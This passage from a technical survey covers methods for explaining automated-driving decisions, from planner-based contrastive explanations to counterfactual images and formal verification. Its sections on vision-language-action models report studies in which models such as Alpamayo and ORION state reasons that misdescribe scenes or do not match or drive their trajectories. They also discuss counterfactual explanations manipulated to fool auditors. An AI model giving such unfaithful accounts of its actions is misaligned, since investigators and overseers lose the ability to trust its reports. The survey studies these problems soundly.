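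The filtered answers stay short in larger trees, which suggests that the method could work for agents more complicated than one that fetches coffee. The test did not measure whether the filter removed anything the questioner needed.

One scenario Winikoff wrote for a separate survey shows how that can happen. A search-and-rescue drone has agreed to guide a rescuer, but its battery is low and it flies towards a charging station. With charging as the foil, the software explains that the drone was not yet at the charging station. This is correct, since the low battery, which the filter removed, is a reason both to charge and to fly to the charger. But a rescuer who sees the drone leaving will probably want to know why it is not guiding them, and the answer is the low battery. A program that guesses the foil can therefore give a correct explanation that leaves out the most important safety fact.

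### Simulating other ways the traffic could have moved

The methods described so far change what the agent does and keep the rest of the world fairly simple. In traffic, other drivers also make choices, which a car's planner has to predict. CEMA (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent Systems) accounts for these choices by simulating many versions of the same scene. Balint Gyevnar and colleagues describe it in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*.

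CEMA first rolls the scene back to a moment before the action in question. From there it simulates 100 possible futures, in which the other vehicles head for different destinations and take different paths, and it records whether the car takes the action in each one. It then produces two kinds of explanation:

- To find a purpose, it compares the futures with the action and those without it on average journey time, collisions and acceleration. The largest difference becomes the explanation, such as "it will decrease the time to the goal".
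- To find a cause in the behaviour of other vehicles, it describes each future by yes-or-no features, such as whether vehicle 1 was slower than the car. It fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to predict the action from those features, and ranks the features by their weights.

Suppose CEMA ran 100 futures of the braking scene. The cyclist stays alongside in 60, and the car brakes in 54 of those. The cyclist drops back in the other 40, and the car brakes in four of those. Braking falls from 90% of futures to 10% when the cyclist drops back, so the cyclist would rank highly as a cause. If the pedestrian steps out in all 100 futures, CEMA cannot give the pedestrian any weight, however necessary they were to the braking. The simulator's range of futures therefore implicitly determines the foil.

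CEMA answers an explicit contrastive question, such as "why aren't you going straight?", by comparing the futures that contain the foil with those that contain the fact.

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on an automated-driving planner called IGP2 in four simulated scenes. In one, the car changes lanes when another vehicle cuts in front of it and slows down to turn right. CEMA ranked shorter journey time as the main purpose of the lane change and the other vehicle's slowing as a main cause. The researchers judged CEMA's answers correct in all four scenes because they agreed with explanations written by experts. Those explanations came from the paper that introduced IGP2, which shares two authors with the CEMA paper. The researchers did not report an accuracy rate that could be applied to other scenes.

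They then raised the number of vehicles in the lane-change scene to 20, which produced 180 features, most of them irrelevant, and CEMA still picked out the same main causes. They also varied the number of simulated futures between 5 and 100, drawing 50 samples of each size. CEMA identified the right causes even with small samples, and larger ones made the ranking more definite. Finally, they made the predictions about other vehicles steadily vaguer until all paths were almost equally likely, and the feature weights changed little.

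The result for vague predictions is reassuring if the concern is noise, but less so if a bad prediction caused the behaviour, as may have happened in the Zoox crashes. In that case, an investigator would want the explanation to change when the prediction changed. The published tests do not settle whether CEMA would identify a faulty prediction as the cause.

Ranking by correlation also may not show which feature affected the planner's decision when several occur together. In the simulated futures, a vehicle that is about to turn right usually slows down and becomes slower than the car behind it, so the regression splits the weight among these features. An engineer could find out which one mattered by changing one feature at a time and rerunning the planner, as in the cost example.

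The set-up also excludes some questions that investigators ask. The test car could see the whole scene, so the four scenes provide little evidence about cases such as a pedestrian hidden behind a van. The implementation discards everything more than five seconds from the present, so it would often be unable to explain why a car did not slow down earlier. The researchers also coded each question by hand to avoid ambiguity in ordinary language.

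### Reading answers from a decision tree

A decision tree uses a series of tests to get from observations to an action, and different parts of the tree can be used to answer factual and contrastive questions. In *Towards Accountability*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues proposed a tree-based method for automated driving that combines actions, observations and road rules. A later version appears in *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary* (Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues, 2022).

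The braking car's rules can be written as a decision tree that first checks whether a pedestrian is near and, if so, then checks whether the left lane is free.

For a factual answer, the program follows the path that led to the action and lists the conditions on it, here that a pedestrian was near and the left lane was not free. For a contrastive answer, it also finds the path to the foil, then takes the last test the two paths share and reverses its result. If the car braked and the foil is changing lane, the paths divide at the test for the left lane, so the answer is that the lane was not free. They divide at the test for a pedestrian if the foil is carrying on.

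Real trees are larger, so the program simplifies their paths. If a path tests whether a distance is below 50 and later whether it is below 10, the program keeps only the stricter condition. It then scores each condition's contribution to the prediction and mentions the most important ones. If the user names no foil, the program uses the nearest path that ends in a different action. The user can also mark conditions that the program must not change. In a scene where the car stopped at a red light, the factual explanation was that the light was not green. The counterfactual explanation was that the light would have to be green and the lane free for the car to move straight on.

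Omeiza and colleagues built their decision trees from driving data rather than from a planner. A driving instructor drove a research car around London, and the team labelled what was in each lane, the state of the traffic lights, the car's next planned action and what it did. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on a dataset of 2,755 such records. The forest predicted the right action in 75% of the test cases and was more accurate for stopping and moving than for lane changes.

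The explanations accurately describe the forest, but they explain the car's behaviour only as well as the forest predicts it. In one test scene, the car moved into the right lane, but the forest predicted that it would go straight. The resulting explanation was "Traffic light is green on ego's lane, so ego moves straight", where "ego" means the car.

The method attaches an uncertainty score to each explanation, and the score was high in that case. In another case, the car moved left and the explanation was that its next goal was to move right. The score for that explanation was zero, meaning complete confidence. The car had actually moved left because its lane ran into roadside buildings. The team had not included buildings or other fixed objects in the data, so no path through the tree could have mentioned them.

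This is a problem for any explainer that learns to imitate a system instead of reading its rules. If a company's planner is itself a decision tree, following its paths gives a faithful explanation. If the tree only imitates the planner, someone has to check that the two agree in the case under investigation, and even then they could have reached the same action for different reasons.

### When the model does not match the road

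Rerunning a planner cannot expose a false detection like the imaginary cyclist mentioned earlier. Suppose the true risk of changing lane was 0.01, rather than the 0.05 estimated in the cost table. Rerunning the planner with 0.01 gives a lane-change cost of 1.5, which confirms that the estimate decided the choice. But an investigator needs camera footage or other evidence from outside the model to discover that the estimate was wrong.

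Most of the computational tests in this section run inside a model whose rules the researchers know, so they can check an answer exactly or compare it with what experts expect. But because these tests run inside the model, a method can pass all of them without anyone having compared the model with real streets.

A system can sometimes detect a mismatch for itself. Fox and colleagues describe an underwater inspection robot that keeps a list of the facts its remaining plan depends on. While inspecting one point, it observed that two waypoints further along its route were not connected, although its map showed they were. This triggered an alert about 186 time units before the robot was due to travel between them. The program could then explain why it needed a new plan by naming the fact that had changed and the later action that had become impossible.

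A car could keep a similar list, with entries such as "the left lane is occupied" and "the road ahead is clear". If a later sensor reading contradicted an entry, the record would show which belief was wrong and which action depended on it. But this check works only for facts that the sensors eventually detect correctly. If the car never detects a pedestrian, "the road ahead is clear" stays on the list, and the explanation for driving on remains consistent with the planner's data.

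## Explanations of learned driving models and tests of their accuracy

The planners described so far contain something a program can read, such as a cost table, a set of rules or a tree of goals. Many newer driving systems replace the planner with a neural network that turns camera images into a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. An engineer who wants to know why such a car braked rather than changed lane has no cost table in which to look up the lane change.

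A neural network multiplies the numbers in the image by learned weights, adds up the results and repeats this over many layers. The last layer outputs a trajectory, which is a series of positions for the car. Engineers train the network by running it on recorded drives and adjusting the weights until its trajectories resemble the human driver's. They don't have to specify a penalty for changing lanes, and the network can produce a braking trajectory without computing the lane change as an alternative.

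Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of open driving models, is a good example. As *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes, the part that produces the trajectory starts from random noise. In training, engineers mix a recorded trajectory *a* with noise ε, using a proportion *t* between 0 and 1:

z = (1 − t)ε + ta

The network learns to output a − ε, the direction from the noise ε to the recorded trajectory a. When driving, it starts from new noise and follows the directions it outputs until it reaches a finished trajectory.

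Different noise can lead to a different path, so an engineer could run the network 100 times on the braking scene and count the lane changes. If there were ten, the engineer would know that a lane change was possible, but not why the other 90 runs ended in braking. Most methods therefore treat the network as a black box, changing its inputs and observing its outputs.

### The smallest change that alters the output

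Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who wanted explanations that would serve people under European data-protection law, expressed this idea as a search for the altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the original input and x′ is the altered one.
- f is the trained model, whose weights stay fixed.
- y′ is the output the questioner wants to see, which for a contrastive question is the foil.
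- d(x, x′) is the distance between the two inputs.
- λ sets how much reaching y′ matters compared with staying close to x.

The squared term is zero when the altered input produces exactly the desired output. In practice, a program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. In the earlier cost table, if only the lane-change risk can vary, the answer is a risk just under 0.035 instead of 0.05.

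The result depends on how one measures distance. For tables of data, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical variation, so that changes in different features can be compared. Finding a sensible measure for photographs is much harder.

A camera image contains millions of numbers, and tiny changes to many of them can alter a network's output without visibly changing the picture. Researchers call images altered this way adversarial examples. They satisfy the formula very well, since the change is tiny and the output is the desired one, but an engineer learns nothing from them about cyclists or lanes. Zablocki (2025), in *Explaining vision-based driving models*, therefore asks for changes that are meaningful as well as minimal.

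The usual solution is to add a generative model, a second network trained to produce realistic street scenes from a compact code. The program then searches for the smallest change to the code instead of to the pixels. Every candidate looks more or less like a street, and a person can describe the difference between the two images, such as a missing car.

### Counterfactual driving images

Researchers at the car-parts company Valeo built two systems, STEEX in 2022 and OCTET in 2023, that explain a driving model's output by altering the scene until the output changes. STEEX keeps the layout of the scene and changes the appearance of its regions, so it can turn a red traffic light green but cannot move a parked car. OCTET represents objects separately and can also move, add or remove them. In one of Zablocki's examples, a model's output is that the car cannot move into the left lane, and the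 program produces a similar street in which it could.

The user can restrict the changes to one part of the image. Zablocki shows a scene in which the car can go left and asks what would prevent it from doing so. The program gives a different answer depending on whether it may change anything, only the road or only a yellow car. All three answers are counterfactuals for the same decision, and there is no general reason to call one of them the explanation.

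A test of OCTET with 40 people suggests that counterfactual images can expose a fault in a model. The participants studied a model that predicts whether a car can turn right, and half of them also saw the images. Nobody told them that obstacles on both sides of the road influenced the prediction. Of those who saw the images, 65% discovered this, compared with none of the others. The group with images also predicted the model's output on new scenes more accurately, with 70% correct against 52%.

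This is encouraging, although the model only had to output a yes or no about a manoeuvre. To use the method on a network that outputs a trajectory, someone must first decide which trajectories count as braking and which as changing lane.

The generative model also tends to change several things at once. In one of Zablocki's examples, cars appear on both sides of the road, but the buildings also move closer, the sky darkens and the dashboard gets brighter. Any of these could have altered the output. To find which changes matter, a later Valeo method called GIFT collects many counterfactual pairs, has one language model describe the differences and another suggest general causes, and then edits new images to add or remove each suspected cause. For the flawed right-turn model, the suspected causes included wet roads, streetlights and dense traffic in the left lane. The traffic scored 47% on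 a scale from 0 (no causal effect) to 100% (a perfect causal effect).

### Explanations that someone has manipulated

Rerunning the model on a counterfactual input x′ confirms that it produces the intended output, but it is much harder to verify that x′ is the nearest input that does. Most search programs improve their answer in small steps and stop when no small step helps, which may happen far from the nearest solution.

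Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021). They trained models on loan and crime data so that an ordinary search found that two groups of people needed equally demanding changes to get a good outcome. An auditor who ran that search would have thought the model fair. But after a small, secret alteration to one group's data, the same search found changes up to 20 times less demanding for that group.

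Their experiments did not involve cars, but a driving company could have a similar motive. A regulator might ask how far away the cyclist would have had to be for the car to change lane. If the search stops early, the answer might be ten metres when three would have been enough, and the car would look more cautious than it is. A regulator can make it harder to produce such a misleading answer by choosing the search program and its starting points. Some formal methods can prove that no nearer counterfactual exists.

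### Finding the objects that caused a crash

Another approach removes whole objects from a simulated scene instead of working with images. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) use it in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* to study a car with a neural controller that crashes on a track full of obstacles. They argue that engineers need different explanations depending on whether they want to reproduce a crash or avoid it.

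Let V be all the obstacles in the scene.

- A sufficient explanation is a set S such that the car crashes in the same way when only S is on the track. No smaller part of S would be enough.
- A necessary explanation is a set N such that the car no longer crashes in the same way when N is removed from V. Removing only part of N would not be enough.

In one example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are sufficient to reproduce the crash, but removing obstacle 3 does not prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also sufficient. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents the crash, although those two alone would not have caused it. An engineer who knew only that obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were sufficient might move obstacle 3 and be surprised when the car crashed again.

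In the three equations for the braking car, the pedestrian and the cyclist together are sufficient for braking, and each alone is necessary. Removing either one counts because the definition of necessity requires only that the outcome change. Someone with a particular foil in mind must still choose the removal that produces it. For the same reason, a necessary explanation of a crash may describe a change that makes the car hit something else.

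Testing every possible set of obstacles would take too long, so the program looks for promising ones:

1. It removes 50 random groups of obstacles, one group at a time, and reruns the simulation after each removal.
2. It keeps the groups that changed the outcome, and discards any that contain a smaller successful group.
3. It gives each obstacle a responsibility score of 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining group that includes it. An obstacle that needs one partner scores 1/2.
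4. It removes obstacles in order of their scores until the outcome changes.
5. It checks whether a smaller part of the removed set would have worked.

The search always finds an answer, provided the car would not crash on an empty track. Poor scores only make it slower.

Yaacov and colleagues tested the program on 15 track designs in two simulators, the fairly simple LiteRacer and the more detailed MetaDrive. Each design had 100 crashes with 15 to 19 obstacles. The program was not allowed to remove the obstacle the car had hit, since that answer would be correct but useless. In every setting it needed fewer simulations than an exhaustive search, although the reduction varied widely. On one LiteRacer track the number fell from 447 to 97, but on MetaDrive's curved track with 19 obstacles it fell only from 340 to 324.

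They then used the explanations to produce counterfactual scenes by moving only the obstacles in a necessary set. With 400 simulations per crash, this method avoided the original failure in every LiteRacer case and had the highest success rate in MetaDrive. In almost every setting, the new scenes were also closer to the original than those from random search or DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from past successes and failures.

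These explanations are faithful to what the simulated car does, because each one comes from rerunning the simulation. But they only identify which parts of the scene affect the car's behavior. If removing a cyclist prevents a crash, the engineer still does not know whether the network misjudged the cyclist's position or the car's braking distance. The tests also used stationary obstacles, which are much easier to remove cleanly than a pedestrian whose movements depend on the car's.

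### Models that state their reasons

Some driving models generate their own explanations. Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, take in camera images and output text as well as a trajectory. The text from NVIDIA's VLA, Alpamayo, is usually a single sentence that NVIDIA calls a chain of causation, for example "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side". The sentence gives a reason for the action but rarely includes a foil, so someone who wants to know why the car did not stop behind the truck has to infer the answer.

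The Alpamayo family has grown quickly since Alpamayo-R1 in 2025. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo2 Super* (2026) describes a version for developers, released in August 2026, with 34 billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine its output). The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* reports that the model is meant to train smaller models for use in cars. The article also gives the commercial argument that a car able to justify a swerve should be easier to certify, audit and defend.

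Alpamayo 2 Edge, one of the smaller models, followed in November. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), it has 2 billion parameters and generates reasons only when needed, which saves computing time in routine driving. This is sensible engineering, but it could complicate a crash investigation, because a network that failed to register a hazard might well have treated the moment as routine and recorded no reason.

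Alpamayo's structure is another reason for doubt. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* explains that the part that produces the trajectory has access to the language model's internal state at every layer. That state covers the images and the car's recent motion as well as the sentence, so the pedestrian in the image can affect the trajectory whether or not the word "pedestrian" does.

### Whether the stated reasons are true and match the action

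In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 reasons from Alpamayo 1.5, each paired with a trajectory, using simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. They judged a reason reliable if it was true of the scene, recommended something safe and made sense. A third of the reasons failed, mostly because they misdescribed the scene, for instance by placing a vehicle from the next lane directly ahead. Reasons for following another car were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but reasons for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42.

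Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 came with a trajectory that did not match the reason. A mismatch was a useful warning sign, since seven of the 26 mismatched trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. Yu and colleagues built a monitor to detect mismatches automatically, but it raised many false alarms. They chose the scenes for variety, so these rates do not describe ordinary driving.

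Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, found a much worse match between sentence and trajectory in Alpamayo 1.5. When the sentence specified left or right, the trajectory ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, slightly less often than chance. For AutoVLA, a model from another group, the two matched in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another.

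The Alpamayo result probably overstates the problem, because Manalu and colleagues checked only which side of the car the trajectory ended on. If the road bends right, a car can nudge left within its lane and still finish to the right of where it started. Yu and colleagues had the same difficulty, and their monitors worked better when they measured the trajectory relative to the lane. Even so, their own figure of 26% is high for sentences that are supposed to explain the accompanying trajectory.

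### Whether the reasons affect the action

A reason that matches the driving could still have no effect on it. To test this, Manalu and colleagues altered the text before the model produced its trajectory. In one test they rewrote the decision, changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", and in another they deleted the text. Because a model may react slightly to any change of words, they subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording. They then compared the rest with the effect of blanking the cameras.

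| Model and dataset | Trajectory ended on the stated side | Effect of rewriting the decision | Effect of deleting the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 8% | 19% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 10% | 26% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 15% | 7% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 19% | 0.2% |

*Effects are average changes in the trajectory, as a percentage of the change from blanking the cameras.*

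AutoVLA's text usually matched its trajectory, but the presence of text mattered more than its content. Alpamayo 1.5 showed the reverse pattern. An investigator who checked only whether the text matched the trajectory would therefore wrongly trust AutoVLA more than Alpamayo 1.5.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar split using the driving simulator CARLA. The reasons a model called ORION gave agreed with its actions more often than Alpamayo's did. But when the researchers took a sentence that made ORION slow down and shuffled its words into nonsense, the car slowed by almost the same amount. Replacing the whole text with repetitions of the word "depicts" nearly doubled the effect.

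The meaning of the text clearly affected how Alpamayo 1.5 drove. When the researchers inserted a reason about a car ahead on an empty road, the vehicle travelled 20 metres less in about six seconds. On another empty route, the model kept producing reasons about speed bumps and animals that were not there, and it got stuck in all four trials. It finished all four when the researchers replaced its text with an instruction to accelerate. The text about animals was a faithful explanation of why the car had stopped, and it was also the sort of error an engineer would want to find.

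Nguyen and colleagues and Manalu and colleagues got similar results, although the first group calls the influence of Alpamayo's text strong and the second calls it weak. Both found that the text's meaning matters for Alpamayo 1.5 and hardly at all for ORION. An effect 19% as large as that of blanking every camera may still be substantial, because blanking every camera is a drastic intervention. However, Nguyen and colleagues warn that Alpamayo, which had learned from real roads, probably relied on the text more than usual because the simulated images were unfamiliar.

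Manalu and colleagues also edited real camera images to remove the object named in a model's stated reason. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, which is good evidence that the text depends on the scene. However, the new trajectories did not always match the new reasons.

### Training models to give better reasons

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose what to do. They compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The trajectories often improved even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

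They then trained a separate network, Pinocchio, to detect inconsistencies between the scene, the stated reason and the trajectory, and rewarded their own driving model for avoiding them. On German roads, 61% of that model's outputs were consistent throughout, compared with 43% for a model rewarded only for accurate trajectories, but its average trajectory error was about 4% higher.

They inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes to test whether this helped in rare emergencies. Their model gave an appropriate reason and a matching response in 7.6% of cases, and Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 4.6%. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five scenes against three and is less striking than how low both scores are.

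Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass every consistency check even if its stated reasons play no part in computing its trajectory. Training may make this harder to notice. NVIDIA trains Alpamayo by rewarding reasons that score well with AlpaJudge, a model calibrated to human judgements. People can judge whether a reason fits the scene, but they cannot see whether it affected the trajectory, so a reward based on their judgements might make the reasons more convincing without making them more faithful.

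### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks much of this effort is misdirected. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Rudin argues for models whose workings a person can follow. If a separate explanation agreed with the black box in every case, the explanation could replace the black box. If it agrees in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which. The decision forest that Omeiza and colleagues trained to imitate a human driver has this problem.

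Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate. One of the paper's examples is a short list of rules, based on age and criminal record, that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts. Rudin argues that when many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one is likely to be simple enough to understand.

The objection about agreement is weaker against counterfactuals, because they come from the black box itself rather than an imitation of it. Each counterfactual is a true but very partial statement about the model. The claim about accuracy is harder to apply to camera images, because a single pixel has no meaning on its own, unlike age or number of arrests, and nobody has a short list of rules that finds pedestrians in an image. Rudin points to networks that identify a bird by showing which parts of the picture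 resemble parts of known examples, with accuracy close to that of ordinary networks, but driving is a much harder test. Zablocki lists a possible loss of driving accuracy among the drawbacks of models designed to produce their own explanations, and Yu and colleagues report that the industry is moving towards large end-to-end models, which have done well in difficult and unusual situations.

One compromise is to use a neural network for perception and a readable planner for the choice of action. This restores the list of rejected options, so an engineer could again ask about the lane change. The perception network remains a black box, and the planner can only use what that network passes on. If the list of objects includes "pedestrian, 12 metres" but not that she is looking at her phone, the planner cannot take that into account.

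A VLA that produces its own reasons does not necessarily meet Rudin's standard, as ORION's response to a string of repeated words shows. According to Foutter and colleagues, it would be enough for each step of the reasoning to depend only on the step before it, so that the images influence the trajectory only through the words. But the words would then have to include everything relevant to the trajectory. "Yield to the cyclist," for example, is a good explanation for a passenger but does not specify how hard to brake.

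## Formal proofs, counterexamples and explanations with guarantees

Rerunning a planner or a network shows what it does in the cases an engineer thinks to try. Formal verification can cover every case a mathematical model allows, so it can find failures nobody thought to test for. Researchers have also used verification tools to explain single decisions, in some cases with a proof that the explanation is correct.

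### What a model checker returns

A model checker is a program that determines whether a property written in logic holds in every run of a system model. If the property holds, the program reports this, sometimes with a certificate that separate software can check. If it doesn't, the program returns a counterexample, usually a step-by-step record (a trace) of one run in which the property fails.

The three equations for the braking car are small enough to check by hand. They have three true-or-false inputs, which give eight combinations, and the car changes lane in only one of them, where the left lane is free. This proves that the planner never selects a lane its data show as occupied.

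Now suppose a more detailed model includes time, and a lane change takes two steps. The new property is that the car is never in the left lane while someone else is using it. A model checker might return this trace:

| Step | Pedestrian near | Left lane free | Position of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | own lane |
| 2 | yes | yes | own lane, starting to move left |
| 3 | yes | no | partly in the left lane |

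The planner selected a free lane, so the first property still holds. The second fails because the cyclist pulled into the lane after the car had started to move.

*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes knowing that a property holds or fails, which a model checker provides, from understanding why. A trace gives every entry equal prominence, whether or not it is relevant to the failure. This hardly matters when a trace has three rows, but *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (2023) points out that traces can be enormous. Much of the research on causes in verification is about shortening them.

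### Finding the entries that broke the property

Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (2009), in *Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality*, developed a method for this for engineers who check hardware designs. They treat each signal's value at each step as a possible cause, and look for values that, if different, would have stopped the trace from violating the property. In the lane-change trace, the method picks out two entries in step 3, which show that the lane was not free and that the car was partly in it.

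Correcting a single value is not always enough to make a property hold. In one example from Beer and colleagues, three signals should always be true but all three are false at the first step, so correcting any one of them still leaves the property false. They therefore count a value as a cause if correcting it would make the difference once some other values had also changed, which makes all three signals causes. They look only for causes of the first failure because, they say, it usually interests the user most. If a signal that should always be true is false at the third and fourth steps, only its value at the third step counts as a cause.

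Finding the exact set of causes is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. An approximate algorithm takes time proportional to the length of the trace and to the size of the property, and a tool displays the causes it finds as red dots on the trace. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the tool became part of IBM's verification platform RuleBase, whose users rely on it extensively.

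Because the method uses only the trace and the property, it works with any model checker. It cannot find a bug in the design for the same reason, but the dots show an engineer where to start looking. In the lane-change trace, the car was moving left because of a pedestrian, but the method leaves the pedestrian out because the property doesn't mention pedestrians.

### The nearest run that succeeds

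Groce's *Error Explanation with Distance Metrics* explains a failure by comparing it with a success. A program searches for a run that satisfies the violated property and differs from the failing run in as few values as possible, then lists the differences. The explanation is contrastive, with the failing run as the fact and the successful run found by the program as the foil. Groce proves that the failure depends on the listed differences in roughly the sense of David Lewis's theory of causation, which is based on what would have happened in the most similar circumstances without the cause.

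The method's main example is a short program that should find the smallest and largest of three numbers. Its one mistake is that when the second number is smaller than the first, it stores the second as the largest instead of the smallest. The property is that the smallest number must not exceed the largest. In the failing run, the second number is the smallest of the three. The nearest successful run changes the third number to 0, and the other three differences follow from that change.

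An engineer can infer from this that the failure has something to do with the second number being the smallest, but still has to find the faulty line of code. The search can't identify it directly because it considers only runs of the same faulty program. For the lane-change trace, the nearest successful run is probably one in which the cyclist stays out of the lane. None of the runs includes the repair an engineer would want, a planner that checks the lane again before crossing the line. Groce's tool lets the user add assumptions and search again, so the engineer could require the cyclist to pull in and see what else would have to change.

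Another flaw of the successful run in Groce's example is that it still gives the wrong answer for the largest number. It passes only because the property is so weak.

Properties that hold for the wrong reason are a familiar problem in verification, and Baier and colleagues describe two checks for them. The first looks for vacuity, where a property holds trivially. For example, "Whenever a pedestrian is near, the car brakes" is true of any model in which pedestrians never appear. A program detects vacuity by making small changes to the property and checking whether the result changes. The second check, coverage, makes small changes to the model instead. If the proof still succeeds when the brakes fail in some state, it did not depend on the brakes working there, and the engineer may have left out a property that requires them to work.

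### Inputs that guarantee an action and inputs that can change it

Logic can also define what counts as an explanation of a single decision. Suppose a car has this rule:

brake if (obstacle AND close) OR fault

Here "fault" means that the car has detected a failure in its own equipment. All three inputs are true and the car brakes. If either the obstacle or the fault had been absent, the other would still have made the car brake. Someone who changed one input at a time would conclude that nothing had caused the braking.

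Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, define two kinds of explanation that handle such cases:

- An abductive explanation is a minimal set of inputs that guarantees the output. While those inputs keep their actual values, the output stays the same whatever happens to the rest.
- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of inputs whose change can alter the output while the rest keep their actual values.

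"Minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would do.

| Set | Kind | Check |
|---|---|---|
| {obstacle, close} | abductive | The car brakes with or without a fault |
| {fault} | abductive | The car brakes whatever is ahead |
| {obstacle, fault} | contrastive | If both become false, the car does not brake |
| {close, fault} | contrastive | If both become false, the car does not brake |

Each contrastive set is a hitting set of the abductive sets, meaning that it contains at least one input from each of them. For example, {obstacle, fault} shares the obstacle with {obstacle, close} and the fault with {fault}. Likewise, the abductive sets {fault} and {obstacle, close} each contain at least one input from every contrastive set. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the contrastive explanations of any decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its abductive explanations, and vice versa.

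The proof relies on earlier results about inconsistent formulas, but the idea is fairly simple. If a change leaves every input in some abductive set the same, that set still guarantees the output. To alter the output, a change must therefore include at least one input from every abductive set. Conversely, if a group of inputs includes at least one from every abductive set, the inputs outside the group don't contain a whole abductive set and can't guarantee the output, so some new values for the group will alter it.

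A program that has found all explanations of one kind can therefore compute all explanations of the other. Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, but according to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), modern solvers can do it in practice, and this is often faster than searching directly for the smallest abductive explanation.

The result can also catch omissions. Ignatiev and colleagues use a small decision tree that predicts whether someone will read an online post:

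- If the post is long, the person skips it.
- If it is short and starts a new thread, they read it.
- If it is short and continues an old thread, they read it only if they know the author.

For a short post by a known author in a new thread, the paper gives {short, new thread} as the only abductive explanation, "by inspection of the decision tree". But {short, known author} is another, since the person reads every short post by an author they know. The contrastive sets show why there are two. One set contains only the length, and the other contains the thread and the author. An abductive set needs a feature from each, so it can combine the length with either the thread or the author. If specialists can miss an explanation in a tree with four features, inspection is not a reliable way to find every explanation for a planner's decision.

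The same tree illustrates a problem with reading explanations from paths, as Omeiza and colleagues do. For a short post by a known author in an old thread, the path tests the length, the thread and the author, but the thread makes no difference once the other two are known. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, cites evidence that the explanations people read from supposedly interpretable models can contain any amount of such redundancy. This usefully corrects Rudin's argument, because people can follow a model without having a short account of its decisions. Marques-Silva also criticises popular methods that offer no guarantee, giving the example of an explanation for a refused loan that is equally consistent with an approved one.

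The basic definition of contrastive sets takes "any other output" as the foil, which works for a rule that only decides whether to brake. In the three-action model from earlier, this definition would give all three inputs as contrastive explanations of braking, whichever alternative the questioner had in mind, so a program also needs the specific foil.

The hitting-set result also requires a sufficient set to guarantee the outcome whatever happens to everything outside the set. The sufficient sets of obstacles that Yaacov and colleagues computed reproduce a crash when nothing else is on the track, which is a weaker condition. An extra obstacle might make the car steer away from the crash, so the result does not automatically apply to these sets.

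### Guarantees for neural networks

Nobody can try every combination of pixel values in a camera image. Programs that compute abductive explanations for neural networks instead use a verifier, software that can prove that no image within a given region changes the network's output. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, build the explanation one pixel at a time:

1. Let one pixel vary by up to a chosen amount, ε, and hold all the others at their actual values.
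2. Run the verifier to find out whether any such variation changes the output.
3. If none does, leave the pixel free for the rest of the search. If one does, fix the pixel at its actual value, add it to the explanation and keep the altered image as a counterfactual.
4. Repeat with the next pixel, letting it vary together with all the pixels that are already free.

When the search ends, the fixed pixels guarantee that the output stays the same however the others vary within ε. The set is minimal if the verifier always reaches a verdict, but it may not be the smallest, and a different order of pixels can give a different set. The saved counterfactuals help answer contrastive questions. For a handwritten "1", Wu and colleagues showed which pixels ruled out each of "8", "5" and "2".

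Wu and colleagues also tested the method on a network that helps an aircraft to taxi. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline using a picture from a camera on the right wing, cropped and reduced to 27 by 54 pixels. With ε at 5%, the explanations included the centreline, as one would hope. Some also included a patch of ground at the bottom of the picture where there was no line, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the network needs to detect the line's absence as well as its presence.

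The explanation depends heavily on the choice of ε. For one image of a "0", an ε of 1% left every pixel free, so the explanation was empty, while larger values added more and more pixels. An investigator who asks which pixels mattered has to specify how much the others might have varied, and a company could choose a value that suits it.

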